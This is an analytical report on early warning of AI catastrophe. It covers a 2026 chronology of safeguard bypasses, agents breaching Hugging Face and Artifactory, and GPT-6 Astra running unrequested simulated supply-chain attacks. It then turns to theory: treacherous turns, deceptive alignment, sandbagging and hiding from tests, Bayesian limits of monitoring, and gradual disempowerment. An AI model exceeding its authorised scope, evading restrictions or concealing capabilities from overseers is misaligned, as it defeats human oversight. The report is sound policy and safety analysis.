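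The evidence points to a report by Amazon researchers as the cause of the order, rather than AISI's April results or the breaches. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order came after the researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) relays earlier reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department.

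The government has said little about its reasoning. Its letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

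Anthropic regarded the order as a false alarm. It found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Before the launch, the company, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had a great deal to lose from the suspension, so its account needs checking. But outsiders can test its claim about the other models, and nobody in government has published evidence against it.

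The department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more innocent requests. Anthropic reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed the old and new safeguards were both extremely strong.

A report of a failed safeguard reached the government and led to a response within days, before any known harm. Early warning needs that speed, but the response also has to address the right problem. While Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI's agents took over Artifactory, and OpenAI discovered this only after the department had lifted the controls. Anthropic had not yet disclosed its own breaches either. The report the government acted on concerned a smaller failure than these.

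Nobody had agreed how bad a bypass must be before a government should step in, which was part of the difficulty. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on added ability. Companies that sell the models should not be the only ones to set such a scale, but having one before the next dispute would help both sides.

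### The testing framework and the pauses

The executive order asking companies for early access to their models dates from 2 June, before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have prompted it. Anthropic says it had worked with the government for ten weeks by the end of June, so the work began about two weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. The timing fits a response to that model, but Anthropic doesn't say what prompted the order.

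Under the voluntary testing framework that followed in August, companies are to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, and the White House does not plan to publish the details. A columnist at Semafor argues that the framework's real use is to give the government time to prepare for what is coming, since nobody can yet certify a model as safe. Thirty days could be enough to patch a particular flaw, but it is far too little time to rebuild a hospital's network. If the results also stay secret, outsiders won't be able to tell whether anyone acted on a bad one.

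Developers have also paused work in response to assessments of capability and of propensity. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). This is the clearest case of a company restricting its work because of a capability assessment. In September OpenAI shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal propensity tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

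Other pauses followed real events. In September OpenAI also paused training and other work with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that bypassed internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Neither account attributes the pause to an evaluation score. In August, a month after tracing the Hugging Face breach to its own agents, OpenAI had announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, but the timing alone doesn't show how far the breach was responsible.

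On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to look for evidence that training rewarded models for working against their developers, or that models tried to do so during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove material from its reports because it is confidential, but not just because it is unfavourable.

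Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, objecting that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security or intellectual-property grounds and choose which staff Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms it criticises come from the published announcements. Even under these terms, the assessors can examine what models do during training and internal use, which outside tests before release mostly miss.

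### How often companies respond

Individual cases can't show whether companies usually act on what outside evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is an attempt to count how often they do. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard.

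Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86 per cent, the study found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if the company named the finding and described a remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

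The 86 per cent figure is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because a developer might fix a flaw quietly or without crediting the evaluator, and the study would count that as no response. Some fixes may rightly stay private, but officials cannot use them to check whether a warning led to a remedy. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 shows that a company can document a remedy and credit the outside finding behind it, although Anthropic had an added incentive to do so because it needed to get two suspended models back on the market.

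Most of the evaluation results in this chronology became public because a company or an institute chose to publish them. They are therefore fair evidence of how well evaluations work as indicators, but only weak evidence of how well mandatory reporting laws would work. A company may publish a high hacking score partly because it advertises how capable the model is, and withhold a result that only makes the model look unsafe, so the number of unpublished warnings is unknown. A law would also require reports from reluctant companies, and those reports might be less detailed than the voluntary ones.

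Outsiders don't yet know whether any of the confidential summaries submitted under California's reporting mandate gave early warning. A mandate might have helped most where somebody already had the information. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April and became public at the end of July. A duty to report could have made them public sooner, but not before the company discovered them.

### An open case: GPT-6 Astra

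On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. On 28 September, AISI reported on tests of a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software to reach those who rely on it. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the targets were outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs. The whole environment was simulated, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

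This result is more informative than a capability score because it combines what the model can do with what it does unasked. But it is less of an early warning than it seems, because Mythos 5's package on PyPI had reached real systems and revealed the broad type of failure before AISI measured how often Astra produced it. The report also appeared 25 days after the release began, although OpenAI may have seen the results sooner.

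By late November it was unclear whether the warning would prove correct. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limits who can use its full abilities. If no such attack happens, those controls may have worked, or the model may behave differently outside a simulation. OpenAI could help distinguish these explanations by reporting how often Astra attempts attacks outside its assigned task in real use, including attempts that the controls block.

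## Warning when failure is sudden

A count of GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks would help only if the model attempted them while someone could still stop it. Some writers on AI risk expect the most dangerous systems to make no attempts that early. They think a system able to cause a catastrophe could also behave well until the catastrophe began, so there would be no incidents to report until it was too late.

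### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a sudden failure that Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. His story begins with ordinary accidents, in which a driverless truck crashes and a military drone kills civilians. The accidents become rarer as the systems get smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sandbox, where its behaviour improves with every increase in its intelligence, but when they let it out, it turns on them.

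Like BP's injury rate at Texas City, the accident record in the story is accurate but measures a different hazard. Trucks crash because their software has too little skill, and more skill fixes that, whereas a treacherous turn requires skill. The sandbox results mislead because testers can't tell a friendly system from an unfriendly one by watching its behaviour. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes Bostrom's explanation that behaving nicely under test serves the purposes of both.

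A system can fail suddenly without having plotted from the start. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it does this by giving good answers and earning money, until it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. An early test for deception would find none because the system was not yet deceiving anyone. In another version, a system doesn't mind being shut down because it expects its successor to share its goals. It malfunctions in a way that leads engineers to believe they have learned something useful, so they trust the next system more. An incident report about that malfunction would do more harm than no report.

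### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2017 that people would fail to respond even to visible signs. His essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* starts with a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone and 10 per cent when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

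Yudkowsky thinks the students feared looking foolish. On his account, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expects no equivalent alarm before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, only warning signs that somebody will always be able to explain away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mainly that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought. The first impressive feats tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so each success also casts doubt on the test. A sceptic can similarly say that the models beat AISI's simulated network only because nobody was defending it.

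Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extended the argument in August 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A warning shot is a smaller disaster that alerts people to a larger one. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would not give one, because it would win on its first attempt. Any disaster people survived would therefore come from a weaker system, and they might draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

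They also point out that primates a tenth of the way to being human did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. Harm can likewise stay near zero while ability grows, then arrive all at once. This is a good argument against waiting for incident reports, but a much weaker one against using capability reports, which measure ability directly.

### Clumsy attempts

Other researchers expect dangerous systems to reveal themselves first. The AI researcher Evan Hubinger started a long debate about this with *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. He expects advanced AI systems to be very similar, because training one costs far more than running copies of it and because rival companies will buy or imitate whatever works. If the first such system were deceptive and its developer missed this in training, all the copies could wait for a good moment and act together, so no single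 copy would try early and fail.

One critic replied in the comments that this required a sudden jump in what the systems could do as a group, from barely able to deceive anyone to able to coordinate a takeover. Without a jump, the critic argued, some systems would try to deceive people and get caught, and others would try despite poor odds because they were about to be replaced. The critic later gave rough probabilities of 90 per cent for a deliberate failure on the scale of embezzlement, 60 per cent for one as serious as blowing up a building, and 20 per cent for a failed attempt to take over the world. These figures assumed that progress would be smooth and that the underlying problem would still be unsolved when systems could do this much damage.

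Hubinger answered that a system facing replacement has less reason to gamble if its replacement will probably have similar goals. Another commenter doubted that his argument needed a jump. A system's skills at taking control, deceiving people, and judging whether an attempt to take control would succeed could all grow smoothly. If the last two develop before the first, the system will make its first attempt only once it is likely to succeed. Sailors planning a mutiny similarly wait until enough of the crew has joined, and the captain sees nothing unusual even though their numbers grow one man at a time.

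The critic and Hubinger disagreed partly because they used "warning shot" differently. The critic included deception discovered in a laboratory, while Hubinger meant harm in the real world. Hubinger compared the difference to studying reactor meltdowns versus having Chernobyl as an example. He accepted that similarity between systems would hardly change the chance of finding problems in training. That concession is important for anyone designing reports, because such findings would appear in evaluation reports.

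The events of 2026 support the critic's view about present systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left a trail of messages on their own developer's servers rather than patiently concealing what they were doing. But they wanted to pass a test that would soon be over, so waiting months would have gained them nothing. Their behaviour is good evidence that models with short-term aims act early, but poor evidence about how a model with long-term aims would behave, if anyone ever trains one.

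### Five premises

Anyone who relies on capability reports to warn of a sudden failure is assuming five things:

1. A dangerous system may behave well until it can succeed.
2. The abilities it needs grow measurably before that point.
3. Tests reveal those abilities.
4. The report arrives in time.
5. Somebody acts on it.

If the first premise is false, incidents will also give some warning, and capability reports matter less. The reports depend on the other four premises. If each of those had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 41 per cent.

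### Would a dangerous system wait?

Ordinary training could teach a model to wait. The essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, on the blog Cold Takes, describes an imaginary model, Alex, that understands how its developers think and train it. While people remain in control, Alex earns the most reward by deliberately appearing safe, and sometimes by deceiving them, because their judgement has predictable flaws.

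Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that a model should come to understand what its developers want before it has long-term goals or knows much about its own situation. Training could then give it the intended goal before it has any motive to pretend to have it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a broader objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to critics who say the work of Mechanize, the AI company they founded, will destroy the world. They say that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They argue that millions of people use AI every day and almost never catch it plotting, and that a theory that treats good behaviour as a possible disguise can never be proved wrong. They add that there is a long middle range between a powerless AI and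 an unstoppable one, in which developers will see problems and correct them, as they did from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

Good behaviour is not evidence of hidden malice, nor is it evidence against it if a treacherous system would behave just as well. In that case, the estimated risk depends on how likely one thought such a system was to begin with. Parts of the theory can be tested. It implies that models will recognise tests, hold back when a high score would count against them, and do so without disclosing it. Researchers have observed each of these behaviours, though mostly in mild or artificial forms, and nobody has shown a model using them in pursuit of a long-term plan. The first premise, only that a dangerous system *may* wait, seems safe enough to plan around.

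### Would its abilities grow visibly?

Inventors have been badly wrong about how close they were to success. Yudkowsky notes that two years before Wilbur Wright helped achieve powered flight, he thought it was fifty years away, and that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. But Wright and Fermi were forecasting from their own sense of difficulty, with no measure of progress like AISI's 32-step attack, on which one can see a model get from step 16 to step 22.

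Some abilities may still appear abruptly, as arithmetic did in early versions of GPT-3, and testers can't count partial successes at a task nobody has broken into steps. Testers who check only the finished model would also miss an abrupt gain partway through training, which is a reason to test unfinished versions.

Failures are harder to warn of in groups of agents because a group's ability can jump without any change in the model once its members can talk to one another, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Testers could look for such jumps by giving hundreds of copies of a model a shared message board in a well-sealed sandbox. Without such tests, the second premise is doubtful for groups, though it is reasonable for single models.

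### Would tests find them?

A treacherous AI system has good reason to behave well in a test of how it tends to behave. But if a capability test shows that the system could do serious harm, a company can take precautions without first determining the system's goals.

Abilities are also harder to hide than intentions. Training on worked examples can undo sandbagging, and a model has to perform well at profitable work, or its developer will retrain or replace it. AISI thinks hacking skill largely follows from programming skill, so a model that wrote excellent software but failed easy hacking tasks would look suspicious. Evaluators could routinely check for such gaps. The check would work less well for biology, where fewer profitable tasks would expose the dangerous skill.

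A capability warning does not identify which model would cause a catastrophe. By late 2026 several leading models could take over AISI's network, so a high score no longer distinguished them. If ten models could cause a catastrophe and one would attempt it, capability tests would flag all ten. Identifying that one requires evidence about what each model is inclined to do, and a model that is waiting for a chance to act can fake that evidence.

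### Would the report arrive in time?

AI systems that speed up AI research could leave less time than past trends imply. Suppose ability doubles in four months, and each further doubling takes 30 per cent less time than the one before because better models do more of the research. If *d* is the first doubling time and *r* is the ratio of each doubling time to the last, then *n* doublings take

*d* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

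months. With *d* = 4 and *r* = 0.7, the total can never exceed 13.3 months however many doublings there are.

| Delay before the response is ready | Growth at a steady four months per doubling | Growth if each doubling takes 30% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 9 months | 4.8-fold | 8.9-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 88-fold |

Real progress would run into shortages of chips, electricity and experimental results long before the formula reached its limit, and nobody knows whether *r* is 0.7, 0.95 or 1. The table shows only that steady and accelerating progress look almost the same for six months, so an official watching the trend would have little evidence of acceleration until most of the time to respond had passed. An alert threshold that leaves room for fivefold growth would be adequate if progress were steady but useless if it were accelerating.

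The public would notice later still. Yudkowsky observes that the leading project determines when a breakthrough happens, while most people judge how close it is by what they know themselves. A report due at release could miss months of internal use, and even California's quarterly summaries could arrive most of a doubling period late at the steady rate. The fourth premise is the weakest of the five when research is accelerating. It is also the one lawmakers could do most to strengthen, by requiring reports during training and before a company's own staff start using a model.

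### Would anyone act?

If the fire-alarm argument is right, no test result would be clear enough to make action respectable. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts disagrees with its account of how people respond to danger. Grace (2021) describes a rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm also rang, and the person surrounded by impassive actors still stayed put. She thinks groups usually come to take a danger seriously as evidence accumulates, people discuss it and a few risk embarrassment, and that fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it.

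The events of 2026 look more like Grace's account. No sign convinced everybody, yet the US government suspended two models within days of a warning, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it had caused any known harm. This is little comfort if the process has to finish within a few months. And companies gave no specific public response to most of the adverse findings that outside evaluators made about them.

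Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks disasters by themselves are no better at producing action. She argues in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) that an event works as a warning only if people already know that it would confirm the danger, can recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. A commenter there quotes the writer Gwern, who argues that people can only infer that an event was a "warning shot", not observe it. By definition nothing terrible happened, so anyone can dismiss the event as a minor bug. After enough harmless near misses, people treat them as proof that the danger was exaggerated.

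Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their example. Experts still could not rule out that a laboratory leak had started the pandemic, yet as of August 2025 research that makes viruses more dangerous continued with few restrictions worldwide.

Elmore's three conditions describe a good alert threshold fairly well. A company names a score in advance, explains why it would indicate danger, and commits to a particular response. Grace suggests that alarms help partly because they let cautious people point to something other than their own judgement. A manager who has to delay a profitable release needs that. People will still argue over what a score means, but setting a threshold lets them do so before anyone has a product to defend.

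### What a clean record is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much these disagreements matter. Let *p* be the chance that a system is dangerous before any evidence comes in, *a* the chance of seeing the evidence if it is dangerous, and *b* the chance of seeing it if it is safe. Afterwards, the chance that it is dangerous is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose an official starts at 20 per cent. All the numbers here are illustrative. The system then runs for six months without an incident. If a dangerous system would stay quiet that long 30 per cent of the time, and a safe one 95 per cent of the time, the result is

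0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.07

so silence has reduced the danger from 20 per cent to about 7. If a dangerous system would hide, silence is equally likely either way and the official is still at 20 per cent.

| Evidence | Likelihood if dangerous | Likelihood if safe | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incidents; danger would show | 30% | 95% | 7% |
| No incidents; the system hides | 95% | 95% | 20% |
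| Low test score; full effort | 20% | 90% | 5% |
| Low test score; sandbagging | 80% | 90% | 18% |
| High test score; full effort | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| High test score; sandbagging | 20% | 10% | 33% |

When a system may be sandbagging, a high score is more informative than a low one, because it still raises the estimated risk while a low score gives almost no reassurance. On these numbers, even an honest low score would leave a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is too high to justify release without safeguards.

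An official won't know whether a dangerous system would hide. Suppose half of dangerous systems would hide from both incident monitoring and tests, and half from neither. A clean incident record and a low test score would then leave about an 11 per cent chance that the system is dangerous. If no dangerous system could hide, the same reports would lower that chance to 2 per cent. Systems that hide account for 93 per cent of the remaining danger in the first case, because monitoring and tests would have caught most of the others. Developers who retrain a model until its incidents stop could have a similar problem, since they may remove only the systems that fail openly.

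Barnett and colleagues would dispute the starting estimate of 20 per cent. Someone who started at 1 per cent would still be at about 1 per cent after seeing no warning signs, if the system would hide them. The formula can't determine which starting estimate is right, but it does show that years of good behaviour will not settle the disagreement, though both sides sometimes argue as if they should.

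### Where concealment stops working

The same cause can make both incident records and test scores misleading. A system that behaves well in use to avoid detection has the same reason to underperform on tests. Adding evaluation reports to incident reports therefore improves warning less than a second independent check would, and it helps least when a system is trying to avoid detection, which is the case people fear most.

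A compute report avoids this problem because a model can't change its own training compute, but officials can't use it to tell a safe model from a dangerous one of the same size. In the example, the report would affect the starting estimate. An official who learns that a planned run is ten times larger than any before it might reasonably start at 20 per cent instead of the 5 per cent used for an ordinary run, and could demand stronger precautions before there was any behaviour to observe.

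### What incidents still add

Even someone convinced by Bostrom should want incident reports. Systems that are bad at hiding will appear before and alongside those that are good at it, and a caught attempt is strong evidence of danger. In the example, an incident raises the estimated probability of danger from 20 to 78 per cent, assuming a dangerous system would show signs of it. If Hubinger is right that AI systems will be very similar, one caught attempt is also evidence that every copy is dangerous, and probably that closely related systems at other companies are too. Similarity between systems makes early attempts rarer but more informative.

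Evidence of failed safeguards is a useful warning whether or not the model is hiding anything, because it reveals weaknesses in the company's own security, such as an unguarded route to the internet or an alert that staff decided to ignore. A system that delays acting could exploit either one later. OpenAI's staff could have closed Artifactory's route to the internet in May without any theory of the agents' goals.

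Deliberate misuse also gives warning, because criminals do not agree among themselves to stay quiet, and many will try before the tools are good enough. Some harm may still be hard to trace to AI. Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients in many hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and the public has moved on by the time investigators find the cause. A single office that received all the hospitals' reports within days would be much more likely to see the pattern, if the hospitals reported unexplained equipment failures as well as those they already blamed on AI.

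### The mix for a sudden failure

If failure may be sudden, governments should focus mostly on what they can learn before a system is used. Developers should report their planned compute before a training run starts. That report should lead to tests at set points during training, before internal deployment, and again whenever testers find a better method. The tests should include training the system on worked examples and running many agents together, and people outside the company should check the results. Each serious danger needs a low alert threshold and an agreed response. Developers should report blocked attempts and failed safeguards within days, even if no one was hurt.

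Officials should also investigate any system that has had either an incident or a high test score, even if the other report is clean. On the figures above, this rule would catch 94 per cent of dangerous systems that don't hide, but only 24 per cent of those that hide from both kinds of report. It would also lead officials to investigate about 15 per cent of safe systems.

No rearrangement of these reports raises that last figure much, so some precautions have to apply to every very large model, including those that pass their evaluations. A company could limit what a new model may reach on its network, keep people in charge of changes to its monitoring, and widen access in stages over several months. A threshold for training compute is a workable way to decide which models these rules cover. Most of the models held back would probably be harmless, and their developers would lose months of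 useful work on each.

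## Warning when failure is gradual

Some researchers think work on AI risk has neglected gradual catastrophes, in which harm accumulates or people lose influence without any decisive event. If thousands of ordinary models caused such a catastrophe together, holding back the largest models would do little to prevent it. Signs of a gradual catastrophe should appear early, but the signs to look for depend on what is building up.

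### Three accounts of a slow catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's example, set in 2040, fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society partly recovers from some of these shocks but is weaker after each one, so it may eventually collapse from a shock it could have survived earlier.

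*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any accident. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people's work. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. If AI did most of the work, companies and states could neglect people with little harm to themselves. If governments responded by sharing out the income from AI, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them, and could lose political power even while household incomes looked healthy.

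The third account comes from the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He expects machine learning to make people much better at getting what they can measure, which is often not quite what they want. An AI system might reduce reported crimes without preventing crime, or increase people's wealth on paper while they lose real control over resources. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises the idea as pursuing easily measured goals well past the point where they track what people want. Its author wasn't persuaded that this is likely enough to worry about.

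| Account | What people could see early | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Break-ins, frauds, power cuts, job losses | How close society is to collapse |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Labour's falling share of income; decisions passing to AI | The loss of influence itself, behind economic growth and better services |
| Christiano | A gap between official figures and independent checks | Most of the damage, once people can no longer check the figures themselves |

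Incident reports are best suited to the kind of failure described in the first account. The kind described in the second might produce hardly any incidents, since Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state run largely by AI could have less crime and less petty corruption. On Christiano's account, the incident count could become misleading, because if a company rewarded an AI system for reducing the number of incidents its staff reported, the system might make incidents harder to notice.

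A gradual failure may leave little time to respond. In the comments under his post, Christiano wrote that the period he described could be brief, with perhaps a year or so before AI systems took over by force. Carl Shulman replied that this stage is unstable because people would use reasonably well-aligned AI systems to undo the damage, but if they had already lost the power to undo it, they would soon lose almost everything else. Annual statistics would be too slow to give warning under either account.

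In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy much more slowly, over decades, as electricity did, and that harm depends more on how people deploy a model than on its capabilities. They think organisations will be slow to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous, and that people will spend more and more of their work supervising it. Kulveit and colleagues expect human oversight to shrink, because companies that insist on it will lose business to those that don't. Measuring whether human review grows or shrinks as organisations adopt more AI could help settle this disagreement.

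### Harms that leave a record

Smaller harms are common enough to count, so they meet Hopkins's condition for a useful safety measure. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives several examples from 2025. After the retailer Joann Fabrics filed for bankruptcy, scammers copied its website and took payments for goods they never sent. Others used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans that they were in a private relationship with him. With enough such reports, officials can see a method of fraud spreading and warn banks before it becomes widespread.

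Reports work badly for harm that has no date, no single cause and nobody responsible for reporting it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites allegations from 2023 that an American health insurer systematically denied care to elderly patients using predictive algorithms. Each patient sees one refusal, which a human clerk might also have made. Usually only the insurer has all the refusals and can see a pattern. Hospitals might notice that more of their patients were being refused, but they couldn't easily tell that an algorithm was the reason.

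Some losses happen gradually, with no single event to report. A young lawyer who lets AI draft everything, for example, may never learn to spot a bad contract. Williams and Scurrell list the loss of professional judgement among the risks to people starting their careers, but acknowledge that nobody has systematically documented it in this group. They also point out that months of use can cause harm that no test before release would detect. Drug companies must keep monitoring medicines for side effects after they go on sale, but only 9 per cent of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for similar monitoring.

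### From 233 incidents to 362

The most widely quoted count comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Human editors review each submission. The count stayed below 100 a year until 2022. Stanford HAI reports 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, which are yearly rises of 56 and 55 per cent. These totals may change because the editors keep adding cases to past years.

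The rise does not show that AI became more dangerous to use. The number of recorded incidents, *N*, depends on three things:

*N* = *U* × *r* × *q*

Here *U* is how much people use AI, *r* is the number of incidents per unit of use, and *q* is the share of incidents that reach the database. Only *N* is known. The table shows what a 55 per cent rise in *N* would mean under different assumptions about the other two.

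| Growth in use | Share of incidents recorded | Incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Unchanged | Up 24% |
| 55% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 100% | Unchanged | Down 22% |
| 100% | Up by half | Down 48% |
| 100% | Down by half | Up 55% |

Nobody can say which row is closest to the truth. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* gives the Index's adoption figures as 88 per cent of organisations for AI and 53 per cent of the population for generative AI. But a firm that uses one chatbot counts the same as a firm that runs 10,000 agents. Adoption by organisations can grow by only another 14 per cent, from 88 to 100, while the amount they use AI could still grow tenfold. AI companies and cloud providers could supply a much better denominator by reporting how much computation customers in each industry use to run models.

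Media attention affects *q*. The AI Incident Database draws heavily on journalism, and Stanford HAI warns that its coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases. After a shocking story, reporters look for similar ones and cover some they would have ignored a year earlier. When readers lose interest, the count can fall even if people are harmed just as often. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Its count is also rising sharply, but both rely on the news, so greater press attention could explain both increases.

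A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey avoids that problem. The share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. The survey still misses harm that a company never notices or that affects someone else.

Officials who want to know whether AI is becoming safer to use should look at the incident rate. For accumulative risk, the total damage and how fast society recovers matter more. Suppose AI does 100 units of damage a year and society repairs half of the outstanding damage each year. The outstanding damage eventually levels off at 100/0.5, or 200 units. If society repairs only a fifth each year, it levels off at 500, even though the number of incidents per year is the same.

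Incident reports should therefore include how long recovery took and what it cost, which California's law does not require. In the survey, the share of organisations that rated their own response to AI incidents as excellent fell from 28 per cent in 2024 to 18 per cent in 2025, an early sign of weaker recovery. These are self-assessments, though, and some managers may simply have become more honest.

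### Harm without a dangerous model

A capability threshold applies to one model at a time. Suppose that over five years, most offices that decide on disability benefits hand their decisions to AI. They use a dozen models, and every evaluation report is reassuring because none of the models can break into a network or help make a weapon. By the end, hardly any official can explain why a claimant was refused, yet no model has crossed a threshold, and the models may not even have improved much. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this kind of drift can happen even while each system does what its users ask.

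Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the danger depends on how many offices use the models and whether anyone checks the results. Compute reports are even less useful, since the models that spread furthest may be small and cheap. Capability tests can still help officials forecast which work organisations will hand over to models next. If models start to handle tasks that take a benefits officer a whole day, a ministry should expect its offices to want to use them, and can decide in advance which decisions people must still make.

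### Measuring what people hand over

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Unsupervised spending looks the most practical to measure, because payments leave records and a bank could mark those that no person approved. They also suggest using the complexity of legislation to gauge how well people can understand it, but this is a weak measure because laws were hard to read long before AI could draft them.

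For critical services such as hospitals and power companies, whether they could manage without AI is more informative than how many of them use it. A regulator could test this with drills, such as having a hospital turn off its AI scheduling for a day. If staff can still run the wards, the hospital has adopted the technology without depending on it. If they could last year but can't now, the hospital has lost an ability, and that loss wouldn't appear in incident reports.

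Existing measures of delegation are rough. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* found that 77 per cent of business use of Claude through its programming interface was automation, meaning the user handed over a task rather than working through it with the model. The figure for Claude's own website and app was about 50 per cent. These figures don't show whether anyone checked the results. A company that automates its draft product descriptions also gives up far less control than one that automates its hiring.

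Human review can weaken gradually without anyone deciding to end it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human review had become the bottleneck in Anthropic's programming because Claude was producing so much code. A bottleneck means that people are still checking, but it also gives managers a reason to let them check faster or less often. Inserting known errors and recording how many the reviewers catch would be a better way to detect this than counting how often they reject the AI's work, since a low rejection rate could mean either good work or tired reviewers.

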